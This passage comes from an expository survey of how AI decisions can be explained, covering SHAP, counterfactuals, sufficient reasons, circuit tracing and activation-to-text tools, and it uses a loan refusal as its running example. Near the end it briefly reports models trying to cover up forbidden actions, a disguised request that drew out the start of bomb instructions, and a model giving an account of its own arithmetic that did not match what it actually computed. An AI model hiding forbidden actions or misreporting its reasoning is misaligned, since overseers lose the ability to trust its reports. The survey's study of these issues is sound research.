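| Compared with (x₁, x₂) | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
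|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| all four, equally | 0 | 0.25 |

The zero for x₁ comes from two effects that cancel out. Stating a single baseline would reveal them, but it wouldn't remove the whole problem. With (0, 0) as the baseline, x₂ still scores twice as much as x₁, because the calculation includes a hypothetical case in which x₁ is 0 and x₂ does matter.

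Whether this is an error depends on what the score is supposed to mean. The score is a correct average over a set of comparisons, and x₂ does affect some of them. But someone who wants to know why this case got this output could reasonably, but wrongly, take a score of 0 to mean that x₁ didn't matter.

These models are arguably artificial. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to models whose outputs change gradually, but it assumes throughout that inputs are independent and all their values equally likely. Such examples prove that the failure is possible but don't show how often it happens in practice.

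The critics would keep Shapley values but redefine the scores, as Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, a set of inputs is worth 1 if fixing them guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley formula then divides the credit as before. In the example, fixing x₁ guarantees the output and fixing x₂ alone doesn't, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. An input gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

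For the refused applicant, neither input alone guarantees the refusal, but both together do, so each gets ½. This is better than giving the whole score to the address, and it requires no baseline. But every other applicant also gets ½ and ½, including those the lender approved. The scores correctly show that both inputs matter, but they don't show which values led to the refusal or what the refused applicant could change.

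Checking that a set of inputs guarantees the output takes too long for complex models, so the critics' software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of cases. If the lender's sample contained nobody with a new job, a new address would seem to guarantee refusal, so the address would get 1 again.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0.0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They report "essentially no correlation", which seems too strong for the irises. The comparison shows that switching definitions often changes the ranking, but not which definition an applicant needs.

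### What defenders can reply

The best defense of attributions is that they help with debugging. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats them as signals to use alongside other checks. When LIME showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting", an engineer could test the suspicion by deleting the word. A false lead wastes some of her time, but an applicant who gets one in a refusal letter usually has no way to test it.

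Newer methods may produce better leads. *PhaseWin* (2026) searches for the parts of an image that support a given answer. When a classifier had made a mistake, this search was much better than older methods at finding evidence for the correct answer, and in one comparison it scored more than twice as high as RISE, which masks random parts of the image. The score measures how quickly the model's support for an answer recovers as parts of the image are restored, so it favors methods that search for such parts.

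Some of the faults that critics find in attribution come from particular approximations, as defenders can also point out. Using too few samples can give an input's attribution the wrong sign, and masked images can produce unreliable outputs from a network that was not trained on any. But Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem and the example with x₁ and x₂ both concern exact values, so better approximations would not fix the problems they show.

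Another common defense is that SHAP has contributed to many scientific discoveries. Létoffé and colleagues quote a paper that makes this argument and mentions more than 34,000 citations, and they reply that popularity can't establish rigor. If SHAP suggests a hypothesis and an experiment confirms it, the experiment supports the hypothesis even if the attribution was wrong about the model. But when SHAP is used to explain why an applicant was refused, there is seldom an experiment to test the explanation.

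All of these replies assume that whoever produces an attribution wants it to be accurate, but people can also make attributions misleading on purpose.

### Which of the six requirements attribution meets

An attribution meets some of the requirements for an explanation, but only under certain conditions:

| Requirement | What an attribution can offer | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | scores for each input | the lender states the comparison, and interactions are weak or have scores of their own |
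| What change would have altered the outcome | the direction of small changes, from a gradient | the input can change gradually, and the change needed is small |
| Why similar cases differ | a division of the difference between two applicants | the other applicant serves as the baseline |
| Faithful | a true statement about a particular comparison | the calculation is accurate, and the letter claims no more than it measured |
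| Intelligible | a short list | somebody explains in words what the numbers mean |
| Usable to contest the decision | evidence that the network used a questionable input | the applicant or a regulator can check the result and try other comparisons |

Attribution helps the refused applicant most when she wants to compare herself with a specific person, such as the neighbor who changed both home and job, because the lender can then use that person as the baseline.

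## Do counterfactuals and sufficient reasons do better?

An attribution depends on which applicant somebody picks for the comparison. A counterfactual explanation gets its comparison from a search for a small change to the refused applicant's form that would have got her the loan. A sufficient reason lists the answers on her form that were enough for a refusal, whatever her other answers were. Neither splits the decision into shares, so nobody has to decide how much of a combined effect to assign to the address and how much to the job.

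### Searching for a different outcome

In a typical counterfactual explanation, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted companies to offer such explanations for every automated decision, favorable or not, partly because companies could do so without describing the inside of a network.

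Their search turns training around. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights, while the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It looks for the input x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's actual input, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets how much a wrong output costs compared with distance. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

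The refused applicant wants y′ = 0. If d counts the answers that change, the four possible forms have these costs:

| Form | Answers changed | Output | Cost with λ = 0.5 | Cost with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), as it is | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| (0, 0), old address | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), new job as well | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), both changed | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 12 |

When λ is 0.5, the best-scoring option is to leave the form unchanged and accept the refusal. When λ is 10, an old address ties with keeping the new address and having a new job. Both explanations are true of the network, but neither is much use as advice. She has already moved, and if she moved back, the lender would probably count that as another new address. A new job would get her the loan, but it is absurd to tell somebody to leave a steady job to borrow money.

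### Which change is the smallest?

Even without a tie, the answer depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT). One white student had a GPA of 2.7, an LSAT score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. Three measures of distance gave three answers to what would have made the prediction average:

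| Measure of distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| squared differences, divided by each input's standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| absolute differences, divided by each input's median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

No student has a GPA of 8.4. The first measure produces this value because it gives a one-point change in GPA the same weight as a one-point change in exam score, although the GPA change is far bigger. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with the third measure, which tends to change few inputs and so gives short explanations. But it can fail on yes/no inputs because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical applicant is from the middle value. If more than half of the lender's applicants have an old address, that deviation is zero and the measure is undefined.

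The search also assigned meaningless values to race, such as −1, until the researchers restricted it to 0 or 1. According to the resulting explanations, Black students would have had an average prediction if they had scored better on the exam and been white. This is good evidence that the predictions depended on race. The explanations for white students did not mention race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race had no effect on their predictions, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs a decision depends on.

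The method treats inputs as independent, so it may recommend changing one without accounting for the others that would change with it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of income, which affects savings. They describe a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to search instead for the easiest action, taking its effects on other inputs into account. That requires a model of what causes what, which Wachter and colleagues considered extremely hard to build and to explain to a layperson.

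Wachter and colleagues often prefer several varied counterfactuals to a single nearest one. For the refused applicant, the two counterfactuals together come close to stating the whole rule. But a lender that may give only one can choose the one that suits it, which Huang and Grote, borrowing a term from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call "explanation hacking". For example, if the applicant suspected that the lender should not be asking about addresses, the lender could give her only the counterfactual about her job.

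### What was enough for the refusal

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define a sufficient reason for classifiers with yes/no inputs. It is a set S of the applicant's input values for which

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that has the same values as x in S

and which stops having this property if any value is left out. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that other researchers call the same thing an abductive explanation.

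Fixing only a = 1 or only b = 0 does not guarantee a refusal, because the lender approves (1, 1) and (0, 0). Fixing both leaves only the applicant's own form, which the lender refused. Her one sufficient reason is therefore a new address together with an old job. It includes the job, even though SHAP gave the job zero when it compared her with someone who had neither change.

Other decisions have several sufficient reasons. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits applicants who pass an exam and have at least one of three things: an earlier application, good grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience. The exam and the earlier application were enough to admit him, and so were the exam and the work experience. Passing the exam was necessary because it is in both reasons. If Greg had failed it and nothing else had changed, the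 college would have rejected him.

Both of the refused applicant's answers are necessary in this sense, so changing either one alone gets her the loan. If both change, she is refused again, but this time because she has an old address and a new job. Darwiche and Hirth discuss a classifier with the same pattern and prove that if a decision stays the same after a change that includes a necessary input, the decisions before and after the change have no sufficient reason in common.

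A change reverses a decision only if it breaks every sufficient reason for that decision. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a student whose rejection has two sufficient reasons. One is a failed essay and a failed interview. The other is a low SAT score, a medium GPA and a failed interview. Passing the interview would break both, but passing the essay would break only the first, so the student would also need a better SAT score or GPA. Sufficient reasons therefore show which counterfactuals are worth trying.

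### How far exact computation scales

To find a sufficient reason, a program can start with every input fixed and try freeing them one at a time. At each step, a second program, called a verifier, checks whether any values of the freed inputs could change the decision. If they could, the first program fixes the latest input again. The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, but *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out that each check on a neural network is NP-complete. In the worst case, the time a check takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes that finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard for yes/no functions in general.

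Testing each input separately and then freeing all the harmless ones together would be quicker, but it can give a wrong answer. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) warn in *FAME* that two inputs may be irrelevant individually but critical together. Suppose a lender refuses only people who have both a new address and a new job. For an applicant with neither, either change alone makes no difference, but the two together lead to a refusal.

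Researchers usually make the checks easier by guaranteeing the decision only against small changes. For photographs of traffic signs, Boumazouza and colleagues let each pixel vary by 0.01. On one small network, an earlier tool took 185 seconds per image and returned 338 pixels on average. Their tool, FAME, took 7.4 seconds and returned 322, because it calculates rough but safe limits on the network's output instead of solving each check exactly. Ensuring that none of those pixels was superfluous raised the total time to 138 seconds. FAME also produced explanations for a deeper network, a ResNet, on which exact methods are currently infeasible, but it can't guarantee that those explanations are as short as possible.

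De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, computed explanations for a network with about 230,000 non-linear units. With the standard definition, explaining one image of a handwritten digit took about four hours. The explanation included 452 of the 784 pixels, all because the verifier ran out of time before it could determine whether they mattered. Their own version, which puts undecided pixels in a separate category, took 74 minutes and named 457 pixels, of which it confirmed about 207 and left the rest undecided. These figures are averages over only three images. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports handling some deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not.

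A credit model may be easier to check than an image classifier. With thirty inputs, it needs only thirty checks, and De Palma and colleagues say the difficulty depends mainly on the number of units that behave non-linearly. But a guarantee against tiny changes is of little use when the inputs are yes/no answers. The lender would need a guarantee that covers the full change from an old job to a new one.

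Measured against the six requirements, the two kinds of explanation have different strengths:

| Requirement | Counterfactual | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | only those in the changes that the lender reports | all those in the reason, though there may be other reasons |
| What change would have altered the outcome | stated directly | not stated, but the change must break every reason |
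| Why similar cases differ | answered if the similar case is the counterfactual | anyone who shares the reason gets the same decision |
| Faithful | yes, if the network really gives the other outcome | yes, within the range that the verifier checked |
| Intelligible | usually one sentence | a short list for a simple rule, hundreds of pixels for an image |
| Usable to contest the decision | reveals part of the rule | reveals part of the rule |

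Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons both do better than attribution on the first four rows, at least for the lender's network. The last row is weaker than it looks, because knowing the rule is not the same as showing that it gave the wrong result.

### Changing the next decision or challenging the last one

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know what to do differently next time, which researchers call recourse. Or she may think the refusal was a mistake and want the lender to reverse it, which is contestation. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) say that recourse assumes the refusal was correct. Good advice should therefore help the applicant repay the loan as well as get it. Telling her to change jobs fails this test because there is no reason to think it would make her more likely to repay.

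For contestation, they ask what evidence should persuade a lender by its own standards. They assume that the lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and that it approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above some threshold. A decision can then go wrong at four levels, from the strongest grounds for a challenge to the weakest:

| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
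| Normative contestability | the lender refused someone who would have repaid | relevant facts that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | the lender refused someone whose true data justify approval | wrong input values, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | the lender gets the decision wrong for someone with similar data | a counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
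| Somewhere inaccuracy | the model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar data | a LIME result that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to reverse this decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the explanation methods in the last two rows can't reach those levels, even when the applicant's intuition is right.

One of their examples is a decision tree trained on German credit data. It refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Two sensible intuitions say that something is wrong: nearly identical requests should get the same decision, and asking for more money shouldn't help. But the mistake might be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was correct. The counterfactual shows that at least one of the two decisions is wrong without showing which. (The tree itself was poor. It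 was right 68% of the time, on data in which 70% of the applicants were good risks.)

They also construct a case in which the refusal is certainly correct. The model's only input, x, is the applicant's true probability of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. The model estimates this probability as 2x when x is at most 0.5 and as 2 − 2x above that. It therefore correctly refuses an applicant with x = 0.2 but wrongly approves one with x = 0.26. The first applicant could point to the second as evidence of an error, but the lender should respond by refusing both.

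LIME is even less informative in this case. For an applicant at 0.6, its output indicates that a higher x lowers the estimate, which is the wrong direction. Yet the model's estimate of 0.8 and the true value of 0.6 are both above the threshold, and every nearby decision is correct.

Anchors, a later method from LIME's creators, looks for a rule that almost always gives the same decision in nearby cases, a rough substitute for a sufficient reason. In the credit data, one such rule was that applicants with a certain checking-account status who wanted a loan for longer than about 31 months were refused. Someone might reasonably think that applicants with enough savings should get long loans. If that is right, the model wrongly refuses some of the applicants covered by both rules, but a particular applicant may not be one of them.

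An exact sufficient reason has the same limitation, because it describes what the model does, not what it should do. The refused applicant could complain that her neighbor, who changed both home and job, got a loan. The lender could reply that it should have refused the neighbor too.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can reach the upper levels. Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models give different decisions for the same person. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights, so repeating it may produce a different model that performs just as well.

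The two lenders' networks make the same decisions on all past yes/no forms, but they disagree about the applicant who enters 0.5 for both answers. Suppose one lender trains its network 100 times and gets the first version, which refuses her, 65 times and the second, which approves her, 35 times.

Of the 100 networks, 65 are wrong about her if she deserves the loan, and 35 are wrong if she doesn't. A network picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. In general, this minimum is the share of networks that approve the loan or the share that reject it, whichever is smaller. The figure is only as reliable as the sample of networks, and it assumes that her data are correct.

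This doesn't help the original refused applicant, because all 100 networks reject her. They might all be wrong in the same way, for example if they learned from a prejudiced loan officer's decisions. Even approval by 35% of the networks seems a better argument for a second look than for an automatic reversal, since most still reject the application.

The second kind of evidence shows that an input value was wrong, for example because a clerk missed the applicant's new job. If the network approves the corrected form, the lender has to reverse its decision or admit that it doesn't trust its own model.

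The third is a relevant fact that was not among the model's inputs. A student accused of cheating can produce earlier drafts of her essay. The refused applicant might show that she now lives in a house she inherited and no longer pays rent. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that with ideal models, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But real models are not ideal, and the lender has no model that includes the inheritance, so a person would have to judge how much it matters.

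### When a counterfactual is enough to demand a review

Huang and Grote set a lower standard, counting a decision as contestable if the applicant has enough information to trigger a review, even if not enough to overturn the decision. They also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. On these terms, counterfactuals can be powerful. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be sufficient grounds for a complaint, even if some smaller change would also have changed the outcome.

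Often the applicant needs more than the counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. It would help him to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness had lowered the score but had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs that supported the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have any.

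Interactions between characteristics make discrimination harder to find. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Changing only her race or only her sex would not reveal the discrimination. To rule out discrimination on five prohibited characteristics with two values each, someone would have to test the other 31 combinations.

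Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, a counterfactual exposes the mistake only if it happens to mention that ratio. It is simpler to show the applicant her file and ask whether it is correct.

They would let applicants ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to test alternative inputs. This makes it harder for a lender to pick only convenient explanations, but the number of questions is limited because the answers may reveal trade secrets or other people's data. With the two-input network, an applicant could work out the entire rule from three questions and their own refusal.

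A parameter log supplies the input values to check and the model version on which to test a correction. An engineer can also run that version on other inputs to compute counterfactuals and sufficient reasons. But the log holds only one set of weights. To find out whether equally good models disagree, the lender would need the training data and would have to train those other models. The log also can't contain the inheritance, because the form had no question about it.

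Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. Their case is fairly strong for evidence about which facts the model ignored, because Article 22 lets people express their point of view on a fully automated decision. A right to an explanation less clearly obliges a lender to train 99 more networks.

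## Can reasons be recovered from the network's internals or its own written account?

Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons come from running the network on other inputs, without looking at how it reaches its answers. A person can also look inside the lender's network and see that it counts the changes and subtracts two if it finds both. In work called reverse engineering or mechanistic interpretability, researchers have looked for similar descriptions of networks that nobody designed by hand. They have succeeded with some small networks and made partial progress with large ones. Language models can also write out their reasoning, and anyone can log that text as another possible source of reasons.

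### Addition on a clock

The best-known success concerns modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock, so ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add this way on a clock with 113 hours. The networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models, in which a step called attention moves information between tokens. The main network had one layer with 512 hidden units and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those pairs but got the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it had evidently learned a method for adding them.

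Nanda worked out the method from the weights. The network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, so that a number m becomes an angle wm, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It stores this angle as cos(wm) and sin(wm), and does the same for the other number, n. Then it adds the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(m + n)) = cos(wm)cos(wn) − sin(wm)sin(wn)

sin(w(m + n)) = sin(wm)cos(wn) + cos(wm)sin(wn)

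Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(m + n − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

A single circle would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. But the network adds the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so its total is far below that of the correct answer.

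An explanation may fit a network's weights by coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs in several ways. The weights that encode the input numbers had a sizable component at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of those. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activation. Replacing those activations with the formulas did not change the network's accuracy. Removing the five frequencies from the network's output reduced accuracy to chance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

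This is about as good as an explanation of a network gets. It covers every pair of numbers and predicts the effect of damaging a particular part. But it took a lot of manual work on a task whose mathematics people already understood. Someone who had never seen the trigonometric identities might have found nothing in the same weights. Nanda and colleagues thought larger models would require automated methods.

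### The same task, another method

Networks can learn to add on a clock in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a 59-hour clock. A standard transformer added angles, as before. When they held the attention step constant, the network still got every answer right, but it averaged the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

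Averaging works because pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the center. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all lie on the line from half past twelve to half past six. The network can get the answer from the line. This fails for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the center. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensated by using several circles. It was right on 32.8% of pairs with one circle and 91.4% with three.

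Which method a network learned depended on its width and on how much the researchers let it use attention. Many networks learned neither method. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a common abstract method lies behind these differences, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still analyzing how two-layer networks learn the task and carry it out. A common description would be valuable for science, but the differences also matter to someone affected by a particular network's decision, because only the averaging network is weaker on nearly opposite numbers. An engineer who assumed every successful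 network added angles would explain the averaging network's mistakes wrongly.

### Separating the features

Nobody can analyze a language model by hand in this way, and many of its units respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition. Researchers therefore often begin with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activations. It rewrites each list of activations h as a sum

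h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

in which every d is a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary and every f is the strength of one feature. Training rewards sums that come close to h and use few features at a time. A person or another model then looks at texts on which a feature is active and gives it a label, such as "Texas".

For the toy network that stored two features in one number, a good dictionary would contain the directions +1 and −1. The autoencoder would still miss both features whenever they cancelled out, because the activation would no longer contain that information.

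Real dictionaries also have gaps, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe as unpredictable in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They also describe the labeling as sometimes difficult. A list of active features also doesn't show how the model got from one to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature typically combines a very large number of units, each with its own non-linear function. Following a feature through all of them quickly becomes unmanageable. A transcoder avoids this by imitating what a layer of units does, rather than only reconstructing its activations, so that one feature can connect directly to another.

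### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used transcoders to trace individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, call the result an attribution graph. They make one as follows:

1. Train a replacement for the model's hidden units. Theirs had 30 million features.
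2. Run the model on a single prompt and record which features are active. Copy the model's attention patterns, and add an error term wherever the replacement fails to match the original.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and delete the weak connections.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Suppress or swap these groups in the original model, and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

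When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have memorized a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph showed that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

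The researchers then changed the model's activations. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Changes in the final answer are the best evidence here, because the procedure guarantees the predicted effect on some internal features.

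This is a much better explanation than a list of important words. An attribution could give "Dallas" a high score without revealing that the model had identified the state. But Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. Even in those cases, they say, it covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The error terms have no interpretation, and the graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't show why the model attended to one word instead of another.

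Graphs are also poor at explaining why something did not happen. In one test, a disguised request led the model to spell out the word "bomb" and begin giving instructions before it refused. The graph showed what produced the instructions but not why the features for refusing a harmful request had stayed inactive, so the researchers had to look for those features separately.

The lender's network has the same problem on a small scale. For the refused applicant, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so a graph of her decision would show only the first unit, which counts changes. It would omit the second unit, even though that unit is the reason a new job would have got her the loan.

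### Taking the weights apart

Activations show what a network did with one input. Some researchers prefer to divide up the weights, which determine what it does with any input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach called parameter decomposition, which aims to split the weights into components that add up to the original. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for each input.

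The lender's weights divide into two such components, one for each hidden unit. The network needs only the first for an applicant with one change, since deleting the second leaves her output at 1, but it needs both for an applicant with both changes. The division describes the whole network, so it includes the second component even when that component is inactive. The published method is much harder to apply when nobody knows the components beforehand, and Braun and colleagues tested it on toy networks.

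Researchers can also train networks whose internals are easier to interpret. For *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the right quotation mark. Circuits in these models were about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. However, sparse models need far more computing power to reach a given level of ability, and training one does not explain a decision that an ordinary model has already made.

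By late 2026, some researchers thought the field had given up on individual units too soon. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected units of openly available language models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using them to change a model's behavior worked about as well as using trained tools, and they helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had hidden in a model.

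Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the most famous confusing units. Almost none of the units in the last layer of an early image classifier made sense. According to Cammarata, design improvements that engineers had made for other reasons left 99 to 100% of that layer easy to interpret, with the same training data and model size. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. If it is right, a log of activations will be easier to read than most researchers expected, but knowing what each unit responds to still wouldn't be enough to explain a decision. Someone could correctly label the lender's two units "number of changes" and "both changes" without knowing that the lender approves people with both, because that depends on the output weights.

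### Would another analyst find the same reasons?

In Méloux and colleagues' experiments on tiny networks, many incompatible accounts of the same network passed the same tests. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) considers what this would mean for a company that wanted to use a circuit as evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic. Two competent analysts who study the same model with the same software ought to arrive at compatible accounts of that logic.

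The test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a previously studied task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The analyst must choose how to estimate each connection's importance, what to put in place of removed parts, how to score the result, and where to set the cut-off. Mahale took every option from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and whether few or many components took part.

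The most common conclusion, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behavior came from many components, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, reached in 28.5%, was that it came from a few components, mainly in the late layers. Two analyses picked at random led to different conclusions 73.2% of the time. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Standardizing the analysis helps, but not enough:

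| What the two analyses have in common | Chance that their statements differ |
|---|---|
| the model, task and software | 73.2% |
| also the method of scoring | 59.4% |
| also the size of the circuit, but not the method of scoring | 27.5% |
| the size of the circuit, with statements only about layers | 27.1% |

Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right and found barely more overlap than chance would produce, which suggests that the circuits differ in behavior as well as appearance. A shorter statement meant for the affected person, with only two possible versions, still differed in 39.5% of pairs. Mahale suggests that a company should be allowed to file such a statement only if a large share of reasonable analyses agree on it. Agreement fell short of even the most lenient threshold, 80%.

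The headline figure probably exaggerates the disagreement between careful analysts. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits got only about half of the examples right, so an analyst could reasonably have discarded them. At a fixed size, the circuits were more consistent than random ones, which gave different statements 42.3% of the time. The study covers one small model and one task, with a second model still to come. But a 27% disagreement rate on something as basic as early or late layers would be hard to defend in a loan dispute.

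### Translating activations into text

The laboratories that did much of this work have changed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which lists Nanda first, announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress.

Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, and now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and models had begun to misbehave in ways that needed investigation, including trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Translating activations into text was working better. Anthropic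 uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built from two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

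‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation and the bars measure its distance from the real one. Anthropic explains the reasoning behind this: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description as right or wrong, but a description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain much of the same information. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

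The tool helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language. A log of a single conversation would not have shown this error in the training data.

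The descriptions can also include false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when details were wrong, and that claims repeated over several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. They also edited a description of a model's plan for a rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is decent evidence that the plan affected the poem. However, the training does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable.

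An accurate translation might still leave out what an applicant wants to know. In the lender's network, an applicant with only a new address and one with only a new job both produce the hidden activations h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. The best possible description of these activations is "exactly one change", which accurately states the property that led to the refusal, but the applicant would have to check her own form to see which change it was.

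### A model's own explanation

Language models already produce text that looks like an explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and one carries the 1. The attribution graph showed a different method, in which one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92 and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model combined the two results to get 95.

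The model's description of how it adds is a correct method, and most people would accept it. The model learned to add from one kind of training signal and learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, so there is no particular reason for the description to match what the model does. A lender that asked a language model to justify a refusal afterwards could get an equally sensible account that had no connection to the decision.

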